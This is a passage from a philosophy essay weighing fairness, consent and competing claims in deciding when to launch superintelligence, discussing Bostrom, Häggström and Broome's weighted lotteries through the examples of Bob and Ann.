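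Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of treating well-being as if it were all that people cared about. He suspects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000, and he calls it paternalism to answer that they are confused about their own interests. He is also troubled that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and he would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

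Age complicates this proposal, because young children can't vote. They have the most years to lose, and many of them would still be alive for a later and safer launch. A majority of adults could therefore approve a risk that was good for the average voter and bad for most children. Parents might vote with their children in mind, but the children themselves would still have no say.

### Unequal claims and a single risk

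Broome's weighted lotteries give people with stronger claims higher chances, but a shared risk of extinction doesn't allow this. Launching superintelligence for Bob also launches it for Ann, so both face the same probability of death however different their claims are.

An official could instead draw lots between launching and not launching. If claims are proportional to gains and losses, Bob's eight years and Ann's 12 would give the launch a 40 per cent chance. Since launching carries a 40 per cent risk of extinction, the overall risk would be 16 per cent. Both claims would have some influence, but a lottery is a strange way to decide whether to endanger everyone. Broome, who thinks other goods can outweigh fairness, could choose whichever option does the most good and accept that it will be unfair to somebody.

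Even if Bob has a claim to research on the diseases of old age, he probably has no claim that anyone risk Ann's life to speed it up. Similarly, a patient who needs a kidney may have a claim to medical help, but not to a healthy visitor's kidney. Bostrom would reply that there is no safe option, since Bob will soon die if nobody launches. That gives Bob a serious complaint about delay, but it doesn't show that his complaint is as strong as Ann's complaint about a risk that other people would create.

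Policy can still reflect the strength of different people's claims. Bob could be first in line for new treatments, and governments could spend more on illnesses that will kill people before any launch. The launch date could also be a compromise. Bob would launch once the risk fell to 48 per cent, and Ann would wait until it fell to 13 per cent, so launching at a risk between the two would give each of them part of what they want.

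But a compromise over dates may not last. The people in charge will often be neither very old nor very ill, and Bostrom warns that each new group may have its own reasons to delay the launch again. If the delays continue, people like Bob will die without getting even a chance, which would have given their claims surrogate satisfaction.
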